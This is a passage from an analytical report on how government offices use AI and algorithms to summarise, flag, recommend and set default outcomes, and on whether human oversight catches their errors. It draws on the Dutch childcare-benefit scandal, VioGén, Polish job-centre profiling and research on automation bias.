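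It is also unclear whether the time the summaries were expected to save has led to more decisions. According to the Open Rights Group, average monthly decisions since April 2026 were about 42 percent lower than in the same period of 2025, and the wait between interview and decision was 29 percent longer. Staffing, policy and the mix of cases could all explain these changes, so the figures don't show that the summaries slow anyone down, but the time saving remains unconfirmed outside the pilot. The Home Office has promised updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

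An appeal may not recover a fact that the first summary left out. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges are allowed to use a restricted version of Copilot to outline cases and summarise the parties' evidence, but not for analysis. A judge who starts from a second summary may miss the same paragraph of the transcript.

### Flags and the choice of whom to examine

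An AI system can shape what an official sees in a file by summarizing it, and can determine which files she opens by flagging them. Suppose the rent-support office can examine 200 of its 10,000 monthly claims in depth and lets software pick them. An official decides each of the 200 on its merits. The other 9,800 go through with routine checks, including some that pay the tenant too much or too little.

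Even people whose papers are in order have to find documents and wait for their money if they are on the list. Selection can also distort what the office learns. Suppose a northern and a southern district each have 1,000 claims, and 10 percent of the claims in each district contain an error. If the office examines 400 claims in the north and 50 in the south, it finds 40 errors in the north and 5 in the south. A model that treats unexamined claims as correct will rate northern tenants eight times as risky as southern tenants, and the office will examine even more northern claims next year.

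The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal is the best-known case of flagging gone wrong. About 583,000 households receive the benefit. The tax authority's benefits office pays an advance within eight weeks, before it can check much, and claims the money back later if the application was wrong. After a criminal group had collected benefits in the names of people it brought over from Bulgaria, the office concentrated more on fraud, and from 2013 it used a risk classification model. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reconstructed how it worked:

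1. The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and kept adding new ones.
2. The training produced a scorecard with points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre.
3. Each month the model scored new applications and changes to existing ones between 0 and 1.
4. Officials checked the 100 highest scores by hand. The benefits office gave a slightly different account, in which they checked in principle everything above 0.8 and then the next-highest scores.

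The officials could not see which indicators had produced a score. They knew only that an application resembled earlier incorrect ones in some way. A flag could lead the office to hold back its draft decision, which delayed the payment. The office usually also asked the family for proof. If an official accepted the proof in full or in part, the office paid, including any arrears.

The model only informed decisions about entitlement, and it did so badly. It had far more authority over the choice of whom to examine, because a high score put a family on the list without anyone having to agree. Under the rule of 100, a family's chance of being examined also depended on who else applied that month. The same application could rank 90th in a quiet month and 130th in a busy one.

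One of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The director of the benefits office told investigators that foreign nationality raised the risk but was never enough on its own to produce a high score. This is a weak defence because the score is additive. Foreign nationality can push a family already close to the cut-off over it, and that family then has to wait for its money when an otherwise identical Dutch family would not.

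The data protection authority found the nationality indicator unlawful and discriminatory. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, for which the model had no indicator, and the office could have used less intrusive data than nationality. The office dropped the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer improved the predictions. Even without the indicator, other data in such a model can stand in for nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives the postcode as an example. In *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million.

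The scorecards that the authority seized contain no indicator for second nationality, and the model treated a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch. Accounts of the affair often get this wrong. A column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists second nationality among the model's indicators. Staff also used nationality outside the model. When looking for organised fraud, they searched applications by nationality, and in two investigations they requested the details of every applicant with a particular one.

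The model that sent childcare benefit applications to officials can be blamed for only part of the Dutch childcare benefit scandal. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). At 100 applications a month, the model would have sent officials about 1,200 a year, too few to account for all those families. Many investigations started from a suspicion about a childcare provider. The tax authority also kept a separate fraud blacklist and refused people on it a payment arrangement when it reclaimed their benefits, according to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*.

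The official inquiries likewise spread the blame. Parliament's first report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, faulted the government, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority, and the cabinet resigned. BTW Media's account of the second inquiry, from 2024, describes a combination of political pressure, laws that left officials little room, a habit of treating signals as suspicion, and courts that upheld harsh outcomes. The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the office does next. If the office asks for a payslip and then pays, the family waits a few extra weeks, but in the Netherlands a flag could lead to a demand to repay years of benefit.

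### When information becomes a recommendation

A system informs as long as the official must work out what the facts mean for the outcome. Designers can gradually shift that work to the system through small changes, none of which looks like a transfer of authority.

| What the screen shows | What the official still has to judge | Level |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay in March: €4,100. Usual pay: €1,400." | Whether the payment counts as income | Inform |
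| "Risk score: 0.73" | What the score predicts, and whether 0.73 is high | Inform |
| The same score in red | Whether the office's idea of "high" fits this claim | Inform, or recommend if staff instructions tie red to an outcome |
| "Probably not eligible" | Whether to agree | Recommend |
| Nothing; every claim above 0.8 goes to the fraud team | Nothing, when it comes to the choice of whom to examine | Automate, for that choice |

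Even a score shown without a recommendation can influence an official's decision. A score between 0 and 1 looks like a probability, but it may only show how a claim ranks against others. An official who reads 0.73 as "73 percent likely to be fraud" is treating the score as a recommendation, and automation bias can then lead the official to follow it without enough checking.

A colour adds a threshold, and a threshold contains a judgement about costs. Suppose a check costs the office €60 in staff time and stops an average loss of €400 when the claim is wrong. If *p* is the probability that a claim is wrong, checking pays when 400*p* > 60, so everything above 0.15 turns red. Now count the harm to a tenant whose claim is in order but who waits three weeks for her rent, say €100. Checking pays only when

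400*p* > 60 + 100·(1 − *p*),

which puts the threshold at 0.32. The model and its scores are the same in both cases. A claim at 0.25 is red under the first threshold and unmarked under the second, and the official who sees the colour has no way of knowing whether anyone counted the tenant's three weeks.

Some systems display scores and attach automatic consequences to the highest ones, as the child-protection screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, does. Under European law, a score can itself count as a decision if others rely on it heavily enough.

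### Safeguards and the evidence for them

If each sentence of a summary links to the passage behind it, an official can check a claim in seconds. The designers of the Home Office's interview tool left such references out of the pilot to keep it technically simple, and some users said this was why they saved so little time. The policy search gave references, and users found the information and references sufficient for 82 percent of queries. These are users' opinions about two tools for different tasks, and they don't show that links lead to better decisions. Links also can't help an official spot a fact the summary left out, because there is no sentence to attach one to. An office could catch some omissions by highlighting the passages of the original that no sentence in the summary draws on.

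For flags, the corresponding safeguard is to mix random unflagged cases into the review queue without telling officials which are which. Suppose the rent-support office examines its 200 flagged claims and finds errors in 60, or 30 percent. It also examines 300 random claims from the other 9,800 and finds errors in 12, or 4 percent. The flags clearly beat chance, but 4 percent of 9,800 is about 390 claims, so they identified only 60 of roughly 450 claims with errors. With a sample of 300, the number missed could be anywhere from about 180 to 610, an imprecise estimate but far better than none. The model can also learn from the random cases, which its own earlier choices did not select. According to the authority's description of the procedure, the Dutch office took the model's cases from the top of the ranking, where checks could reveal false alarms but not the errors the model had missed.

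The drawback is that the office examines 300 people it does not suspect. It can reduce the burden on them by paying them on time while it checks, which the Dutch office did not always do for the families it flagged.

To measure omissions in summaries, a reader must start from the transcript. She lists the facts on which the outcome could depend, and only then checks whether the summary includes them. The office can report the omission rate per fact or per applicant, and the two can differ widely. Suppose 200 applicants have one transcript each, every transcript contains five decisive facts, and the summaries include 960 of the 1,000. The omission rate per fact is 4 percent, but if each missing fact belongs to a different applicant, 40 people, or 20 percent, have a summary that omits a decisive fact.

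Waiting for complaints is no substitute for checking the summaries. The Home Office's inbox for reporting bad summaries received seven reports in four months, while the specialists failed 45 of the 203 summaries they checked. The applicant is best able to spot a missing fact because she knows what she said in the interview. Applicants may correct the interview record, but they never see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them that it has used AI on their claim. Showing them the summary would take time and often an interpreter, though probably less of both than an appeal.

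## Recommend: proposals that an official must adopt

A recommendation leaves the official to agree or disagree with an outcome that the software has already named. In the rent-support office, that happens in three stages:

1. The software compares the claim with its rules, or with patterns in past claims, and proposes an outcome. It may add a score or a written reason.
2. The official compares the proposal with the file, as thoroughly as her time allows.
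3. She confirms the proposal, or she departs from it and enters a different outcome.

Whether this check improves decisions depends on how well she picks the proposals to depart from. Suppose that a share *a* of the proposals are right. She departs from a share *d* of the wrong ones, which corrects them, and from a share *f* of the right ones, which spoils them. The share of correct decisions is then

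*a*·(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)·*d*,

and she improves on the software only if *d*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*). If the software is right about 90 percent of claims, she has to be more than nine times as likely to depart from a wrong proposal as from a right one. At 99 percent, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. Better software makes it harder for the official to add anything.

The override rate, the share of outputs that officials depart from, doesn't show which side of that line an office is on. Suppose two offices each receive 9,000 right proposals and 1,000 wrong ones, and officials in each override 330, a rate of 3.3 percent. In the first office, they correct 150 wrong proposals but make 180 right ones wrong, so the office would have done better without the overrides. In the second, they correct 312 and make 18 wrong.

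### What pulls officials towards the proposal

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error, which Green (2021) describes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alert, and a commission error is following wrong advice despite evidence against it. An official makes a commission error if she confirms the refusal of the tenant with severance pay even though the monthly figures look odd.

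Anchoring is a related effect, in which people's estimates stay close to the first number they see. An official who would have set a hardship payment at €450 on her own might settle on €350 if the software proposes €310. The office's records would show an override, even though the software's proposal lowered her figure by €100.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The researchers had made up the suggestions,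 so the experiment shows how people respond to supposed AI advice but doesn't measure how often a real product misleads them.

Other experiments have found less automation bias. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies showed it and four did not. Five of the nine recruited crowdworkers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. Where experts did something close to their own job, the studies found weak evidence of automation bias or none, though the radiologists are an exception. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result, so a city can't apply a percentage from a hospital experiment to its own office.

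Officials may also have good personal reasons to agree with a proposal that they doubt. Green notes that Allegheny County, for example, requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides of its child-protection tool. Let *p* be the probability, in the official's own mind, that the proposal is wrong. If she adopts a wrong proposal, she faces blame *A*. If she departs from a right one, she faces blame *D*. Departing also costs her *j* in paperwork. An official who looks only to her own position departs when *p·A* > (1 − *p*)·*D* + *j*, which means when

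*p* > (*D* + *j*)/(*A* + *D*).

If blame is equal and there is no paperwork, the official overrides a proposal when she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. Suppose instead that wrongly overriding brings three times as much blame as wrongly agreeing (*D* = 3, *A* = 1) and that the paperwork adds a burden of *j* = 0.4. She then overrides only if she is more than 85 percent sure that the proposal is wrong, so she will still sign a refusal that she is 80 percent sure is wrong. Training her to resist automation bias would not change this, because her decision doesn't come from a psychological bias.

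### What pulls them away

Officials can also trust a system too little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes algorithm aversion, in which people prefer human judgement even when they know that the algorithm is more accurate. Seeing the algorithm make mistakes can cause this aversion. An official who has seen the software misread three severance payments may start to doubt its proposals about ordinary wages, even though those are almost always right.

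According to Green, judges in several American jurisdictions frequently rejected risk tools' recommendations to release defendants before trial and kept them in jail. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. This is one form of selective adherence, in which people follow advice that fits their existing beliefs and discount advice that doesn't.

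Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three survey experiments in the Netherlands, two with citizens (605 and 904 participants) and one with 1,345 civil servants. This earlier study used algorithmic predictions rather than language models. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that it came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers concluded that they had found no evidence of automation bias. This result counts against a special deference to machines, but people might still defer too much to both algorithms and experts.

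In the second experiment, citizens were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants, who took part shortly after the childcare-benefit scandal, did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but nobody can check it without a comparable sample from before the scandal.

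Selective adherence can harm one group more than another even when the software makes the same number of errors for both. Suppose the rent-support software wrongly proposes to refuse 100 tenants from each of two neighbourhoods. If officials catch 40 of the errors in one neighbourhood and 20 in the other, 60 tenants in the first and 80 in the second lose their support. A test of the software alone would show no difference between the neighbourhoods.

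### Whether people with advice beat the machine alone

Someone who defends a human check on accuracy grounds usually assumes that a person and a machine together decide better than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this assumption with 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*,

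*g* = *J*·(*M*₁ − *M*₂)/*s*,

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the average scores of two groups, *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *J* is a small correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means that the first group did better by half a standard deviation.

People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as at the recommend level. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as an official does when she grants or refuses a claim.

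The average conceals a sharp split. When the human alone was better than the AI, adding the AI's advice produced a gain over both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI alone was better, the combination fell short of it (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same screen, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
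| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, participants changed more right answers to wrong ones than they corrected, for a net loss of four percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at the task are also worse at telling when to trust the machine. The experiments did not test this hypothesis directly, but it fits the condition on *d* and *f*.

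Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents also did the searching, reading and extracting, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each of three steps. But the two analyses share almost no studies, so the second lends some support to the first.

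If the law requires a person to decide, or if nobody would trust the software alone with a finding of hardship, the realistic comparison is with an official who has no advice, rather than with the better of the official or the software alone. By that standard, advice helped on average. The experiments also needed tasks with a measurable result, and a finding of "exceptional hardship" can't be checked against a known correct answer. *Street-Level AI* (2025) compared several language models' rankings of households with an official points system and with caseworkers' decisions. Without adaptation to the task, the models matched neither. The comparison doesn't show who was right, and newer models may do better.

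### Advice that comes with an argument

A risk score gives the official a number, while a language model can also give her a paragraph explaining why a tenant doesn't qualify. That paragraph may contain the fact she needs to disagree with the recommendation, or it may just persuade her to accept it.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared doctors' answers with and without a language model's advice across 736 responses. When the doctor's own answer was wrong and the advice was right, doctors switched in 64.3 percent of cases. When the doctor was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 64.6 percent. Doctors therefore ended up right about 64 percent of the time in both kinds of disagreement. Always following the model would have been more accurate if the model was right in more than 64 percent of these disagreements, and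 always ignoring it would have been more accurate if the model was right in fewer than about 36 percent.

When doctors judged that at least one cited source supported the advice, they adopted correct advice in 77 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent otherwise. But they also resisted wrong advice in only 35 percent of cases, compared with 92 percent otherwise. Linking an AI's claims to their sources lets officials check them, but it can also make wrong claims more convincing. However, the doctors themselves judged whether the sources were supportive, and those who already believed the advice may have been more likely to say that a source supported it. The citations may therefore have caused only part of the difference.

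In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants searched for information with a chatbot. Trust in chatbots improved their accuracy when the chatbot's first answer was correct and reduced it when the answer was wrong. Participants who were more familiar with chatbots were also less accurate when the first answer was wrong. Officials who have experience with such tools may therefore still miss the tools' mistakes.

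Two clinical trials show that physicians can miss much of the potential benefit of AI advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored a median of 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a newer trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did improve with AI, whether they used it as a first or a second opinion, but they still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

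Evidence from benefits offices is thin. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper about access to American food assistance, mentions a randomised trial in which accurate chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions, but answering a question about the rules is a different task from deciding a claim. Outside the laboratory, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that physicians had adopted a chatbot's assessments as their own. The notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help were almost impossible to tell apart from those of physicians who did not. This is some evidence that laboratory results may overstate the problem, although the chatbot could still have changed a few decisions without the notes showing it.

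### Override rates in Poland and Spain

From 2014 to 2019, all Polish job centres had to use a computer tool to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. According to GISWatch, a digital rights publication, a clerk interviewed each person at a screen, the software gave every entry between 0 and 8 points, and the total determined the profile. Many questions sounded open but had a closed list of answers. *Profiling von Arbeitslosen*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, gives the example of a question about the main obstacle to finding work, for which clerks chose from 22 answers. The tool put 2 percent of people in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third.

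Clerks could reject the result, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Mostly they lacked the time to think about individual cases, but they also feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision, which is the blame *D*. The labour ministry had meant the tool as advice but also wanted more uniform decisions, and a clerk could hardly serve both aims. Uniformity was a defensible goal. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* recounts that critics of the previous system had complained that clerks' discretion made it opaque and favoured the higher-skilled.

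The clerks' agreement with 99 percent of the profiles is weak evidence of the tool's quality, because there are strong reasons to doubt that so many of them were right. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found unreliable data, a misapplied psychometric model and a formula that its makers had fitted to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analysis.

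The rate limits how many errors the clerks could have corrected by overriding. If 10 percent of the profiles were wrong and clerks rejected 1 percent of all profiles, they fixed at most a tenth of the errors that way, even if every rejection was justified. They might have prevented other errors earlier by choosing a different answer from the list of 22 so that the software produced the profile they wanted. The statistics would not show an override, even though the clerk had decided the outcome.

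Spain's VioGén has higher stakes. Police officers ask a woman who reports domestic violence a fixed series of questions, and the software scores her risk of further attacks from none to extreme. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers discreetly check on her from time to time if her score is among the lowest. If it is among the highest, they may give her an alarm button, track the aggressor's movements or guard her home. They also send the score to the prosecutors and judges in her case and reassess the risk periodically.

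Officers may change the risk score but keep it in 95 percent of cases, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. Eticas, which audits algorithms, had offered the interior ministry a free internal audit. When nothing came of the offer, it studied the system from outside. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that this work included interviews with survivors.

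When an official accepts a wrong recommendation, the result can be fatal. In Madrid in 2022, VioGén rated Lobna Hemid's risk as low. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star, describes the case but also credits the system with reducing repeat attacks overall.

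National figures are hard to interpret. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) quotes interior ministry figures showing that about 8 percent of women scored as negligible risk and 14 percent of those scored as low risk later reported further harm. These are not error rates, because low risk doesn't mean no risk, and some women never report another attack. The score also affects what the police do, which can change the outcome. If they guard a high-risk woman's home and nobody attacks her, the score will look like a false alarm even if the guard saved her life. To judge the officers' decisions, one would need to compare what happened to the 5 percent of women whose scores they changed with what happened to similar women whose scores they left alone.

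The tool's defenders explain the 95 percent differently. Professor López-Ossorio told ABC News that experienced officers tend to trust the result and that the tool reduces the bias in their subjective judgements. He may be right, but the 95 percent doesn't show that the tool is good, because officers with no time to question a poor tool would also keep nearly all its scores. *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The Star, 2025) reports that the Spanish government has since announced a major overhaul, so the 95 percent may not describe current practice.

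Most research on overreliance looks at the limits of people's attention. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues from the Polish case that this is too narrow, because policy, office organisation, professional standards and the technology itself also shape what frontline staff can oversee. A warning about automation bias is not enough for a clerk who has four minutes per person and a supervisor who dislikes exceptions.

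### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some call for "meaningful" oversight without defining the term. He argues that all three approaches assume people can judge which outputs are wrong. People are mostly poor at this, and the usual remedies of explanations and training help little or can make things worse.

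Green also argues that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it does harm, because it makes a flawed tool look safe enough to use. His example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider the score when sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to justify that influence. Green thinks the court should have examined the quality of COMPAS and whether such a tool belonged in sentencing at all.

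Oversight also shifts blame to frontline staff. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief called the case sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers could have investigated better, but they had not chosen to use the system. Green adds that the Austrian employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise but, when critics objected, described it as merely a second opinion.

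However, officials do catch some errors. Green cites a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which found that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the child-protection tool's errors. People also have information that a tool lacks. Green underrates this when he says that an agency should improve or abandon an algorithm that needs many overrides. If no register recorded the tenant's payment as severance, better software would not have helped her, but an official could have asked her about it. The 2024 meta-analysis is consistent with this, since it found gains where people were better than the AI.

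Design can also improve how people use AI recommendations. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants used an AI's recommendations to predict people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. They decided more accurately and relied on the AI more appropriately when an algorithm chose which language-model analyses to show them.

These replies weaken the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they do much less to answer the charge that oversight makes bad tools look respectable. An agency can write "an official makes the final decision" into its procedure without showing that its officials catch the tool's errors. Green doesn't want to abolish human involvement either. He would require an agency to justify a tool in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to submit the justification for public review and approval before using the tool. How much the tool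 may do would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. Under this test, the rent-support office could let reliable software calculate the monthly amount, but an official would remain mainly or entirely responsible for finding exceptional hardship.

### Safeguards at the moment of decision

One of the more promising safeguards is to have the official record her own judgement before she sees the proposal. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions, and it keeps the proposal from influencing her first judgement. But people can still change a right answer to a wrong one afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments they switched to the AI's side of a 25 percent threshold, correcting 29 wrong answers but changing 38 right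 answers to wrong ones. Time pressure made such errors more serious but not more frequent.

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), too, people shifted their first guesses towards a language model's. They shifted less when the model was wrong, which suggests some ability to recognise bad advice, but their overall accuracy did not improve. The experiment used a version of GPT-3.5, an old model, so the quality of its advice may explain why accuracy did not improve.

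Judging a claim before seeing the software's proposal also uses up much of the time that the software was supposed to save. The rent-support office has time for only 1,500 proper eligibility checks a month. Its officials could judge first in a random sample of 300 claims, which would take a fifth of their working time. Recording those first judgements would also help the office measure how much the proposals sway its officials.

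Another safeguard is to ask officials for reasons when they agree with a recommendation as well as when they override it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that the VioGén audit recommended having officers justify every score. In the blame example, requiring equal paperwork for both choices cancels out *j* and lowers the threshold for an override from 0.85 to 0.75. The rest of the imbalance comes from unequal blame, and to remove it managers would have to treat a careless agreement as seriously as a mistaken override. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* offers some support for this, citing evidence that people show less automation bias when they have to account for their decisions to others.

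At two minutes per claim, writing reasons for every decision would take 333 of the office's 750 working hours a month. If a fifth of the proposals are refusals, requiring reasons only when officials confirm a refusal would take at most 67 hours. The wording of the question also matters, because an official who has to explain why she agrees can paste "income above limit" 2,000 times. If she must instead list any unusual payments from the past year and say what they were for, she has to look at the monthly figures and will probably notice the payment in March.

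Explanations from the software are a less certain remedy. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 update they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, warns that they can increase trust in wrong recommendations. These findings are compatible, because following a mostly accurate system more often raises people's average score but also lets more of the system's errors through. The same review reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, so putting the payslip next to the proposal may help more than a longer explanation.

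The office could also stop proposing an outcome for the part of the claim that needs judgement. The software would add up the ordinary wages, ask the official whether the March severance payment counts as income, and then use her answer to check the claim against the limit. She would decide about the payment before seeing the word "refuse" on her screen. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis divided the work in advance like this, too few to show whether it helped. In the 2026 update, some division of labour was associated with better results, but the researchers caution that other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

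## Default: outcomes that stand unless someone stops them

When an office moves from recommendations to a default, outcomes take effect unless an official stops them. Suppose the rent-support office no longer asks officials to confirm each outcome and, at the end of the month, sends every letter that no official has held back. The software stays the same, and officials can still change its proposals, but the 8,500 outcomes that officials have no time to check now bind tenants. If 6 percent of those are wrong, the office makes 510 unchecked mistakes a month.

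Under the old procedure, officials who refused to sign unread claims would have built up a backlog, and managers who saw it grow might have hired staff. A default creates no backlog, so the office loses the clearest sign that it has too few people to check its decisions.

### Who has to act, and at what cost

Defaults in public decisions take three forms, which differ in who carries the burden of stopping a mistake.

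| Form | Who must act to change the outcome | What it costs that person | What that person can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto within a time limit | An official | A few minutes per case, out of a fixed number of hours | The file and the scheduled outcome |
| Presumption that needs reasons to depart from | An official | A stated reason, and perhaps blame if the departure turns out badly | The file, the presumed outcome and sometimes the person concerned |
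| Objection before a deadline | The affected person | Finding evidence, filling in a form, sometimes paying for help | A letter, and whatever she knows about her own life |

Officials are trained to read the file, and a veto takes little effort in any single case, but they may not have time to review every case when many share one deadline. Røhl found no example of this default form in administrative decisions, so most of what researchers know about it comes from control rooms and vehicles.

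A presumption is a rule in law or policy that sets the outcome for a category of cases and requires an official who wants a different outcome to justify it. It is a default in the strict sense only if the presumed outcome takes effect without any action by the official. If a judge still has to rule in every case, the system is recommending, and the duty to give reasons makes it harder to disagree than to agree. Many people call that a default too, because only disagreeing requires a justification.

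An objection has to come from the person affected, who knows the facts of her case best but knows the least about how the office calculated the result. If she doesn't object, she may agree with the result, but the letter may also have gone to an old address, she may not have understood it, or her former employer may no longer have the payslips she needs as evidence.

### What an office can infer from silence

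A default treats silence as agreement. Whether that is sensible depends on how differently people behave when the outcome is right and when it is wrong. Say that a share *a* of the scheduled outcomes are right, that a share *u* of the people with a right outcome stay silent, and that a share *v* of those with a wrong outcome do. Among the silent cases, the share of right outcomes is

*a·u* / (*a·u* + (1 − *a*)·*v*).

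Suppose that 80 percent of the outcomes are right. If objecting is easy, perhaps 95 percent of people with a right outcome stay silent, but only 20 percent of those with a wrong one do. Then 95 percent of the silent cases are right, because people have objected to most of the wrong outcomes. If objecting is so hard that 70 percent stay silent in both groups, 80 percent of the silent cases are right. That is the same share as before the office sent its letters, so the office has learned nothing from the silence about which outcomes are right.

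The same formula applies to officials with a veto. An outcome they let through is probably better than average if they open every file, but the lack of a veto is almost no evidence of that when they open only one file in ten.

### How strongly defaults steer people

Psychologists usually study defaults by selecting an option in advance and counting how many people keep it. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 results from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants in total. Each result compared an opt-out design, in which an option applies unless the person declines it, with an opt-in design, in which it applies only if she asks for it. They measured the difference with Cohen's *d*, which is in standard deviations like Hedges' *g*. When *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people who end up with the option in the two designs, the usual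 conversion is

*d* = 2·arcsin√*p*₁ − 2·arcsin√*p*₂.

The average effect was *d* = 0.68, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. In yes-or-no choices, the opt-out design raised the share of people who ended up with the option by 27 percentage points on average.

The spread around that average matters at least as much. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect and two went the other way. About 98 percent of the variation reflected real differences between the studies instead of chance. With so little due to chance, the results all carry roughly equal weight in the average, so the standard deviation of the true effects is roughly the standard error times the square root of the number of results, or 0.077 × √58 ≈ 0.58. If the effects follow a bell curve, a new default could have almost any effect between −0.5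 and 1.8, so a city can't look up how strongly its own default will work.

Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that journals had inflated the average effect by leaving out small ones. If anything, large effects were missing. But their search ended in 2017, and *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that more recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects.

Defaults can work in three ways. People may read the default as advice from whoever set it (endorsement), treat it as something they already have and would lose (endowment), or keep it because changing it takes effort (ease). Two trained raters judged how much each study's design relied on each of these. Studies that relied more on endorsement or endowment tended to find larger effects, but those that relied more on ease did not. The result for ease is weak evidence about public offices, because the studies hardly varied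 how difficult it was to leave the default, whereas governments do. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

The experiments also compare two opposite defaults, whereas a city that moves from recommending to a default is replacing a required choice with a default. *The Limits of Defaults* describes an experiment on organ donation that included all three arrangements. When donating was the default, 82 percent agreed to donate, compared with 79 percent when participants had to choose and 42 percent when not donating was the default. The default that matched what most people chose when required to do so changed the result by only 3 points, while the default that went against it changed the result by 37.

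A more basic difference between tenants and the participants is that a tenant whose support is about to end cares about the outcome. Many of the experiments concern products, health or the environment, where a person may not care much either way. If the tenant lets a refusal stand, she hasn't come to prefer it. Endorsement may still play a part, since she may assume that the office knows the rules better than she does. In experiments, a default has less effect on people who distrust whoever set it. But distrust gives the tenant little protection, because she still has to find the payslip.

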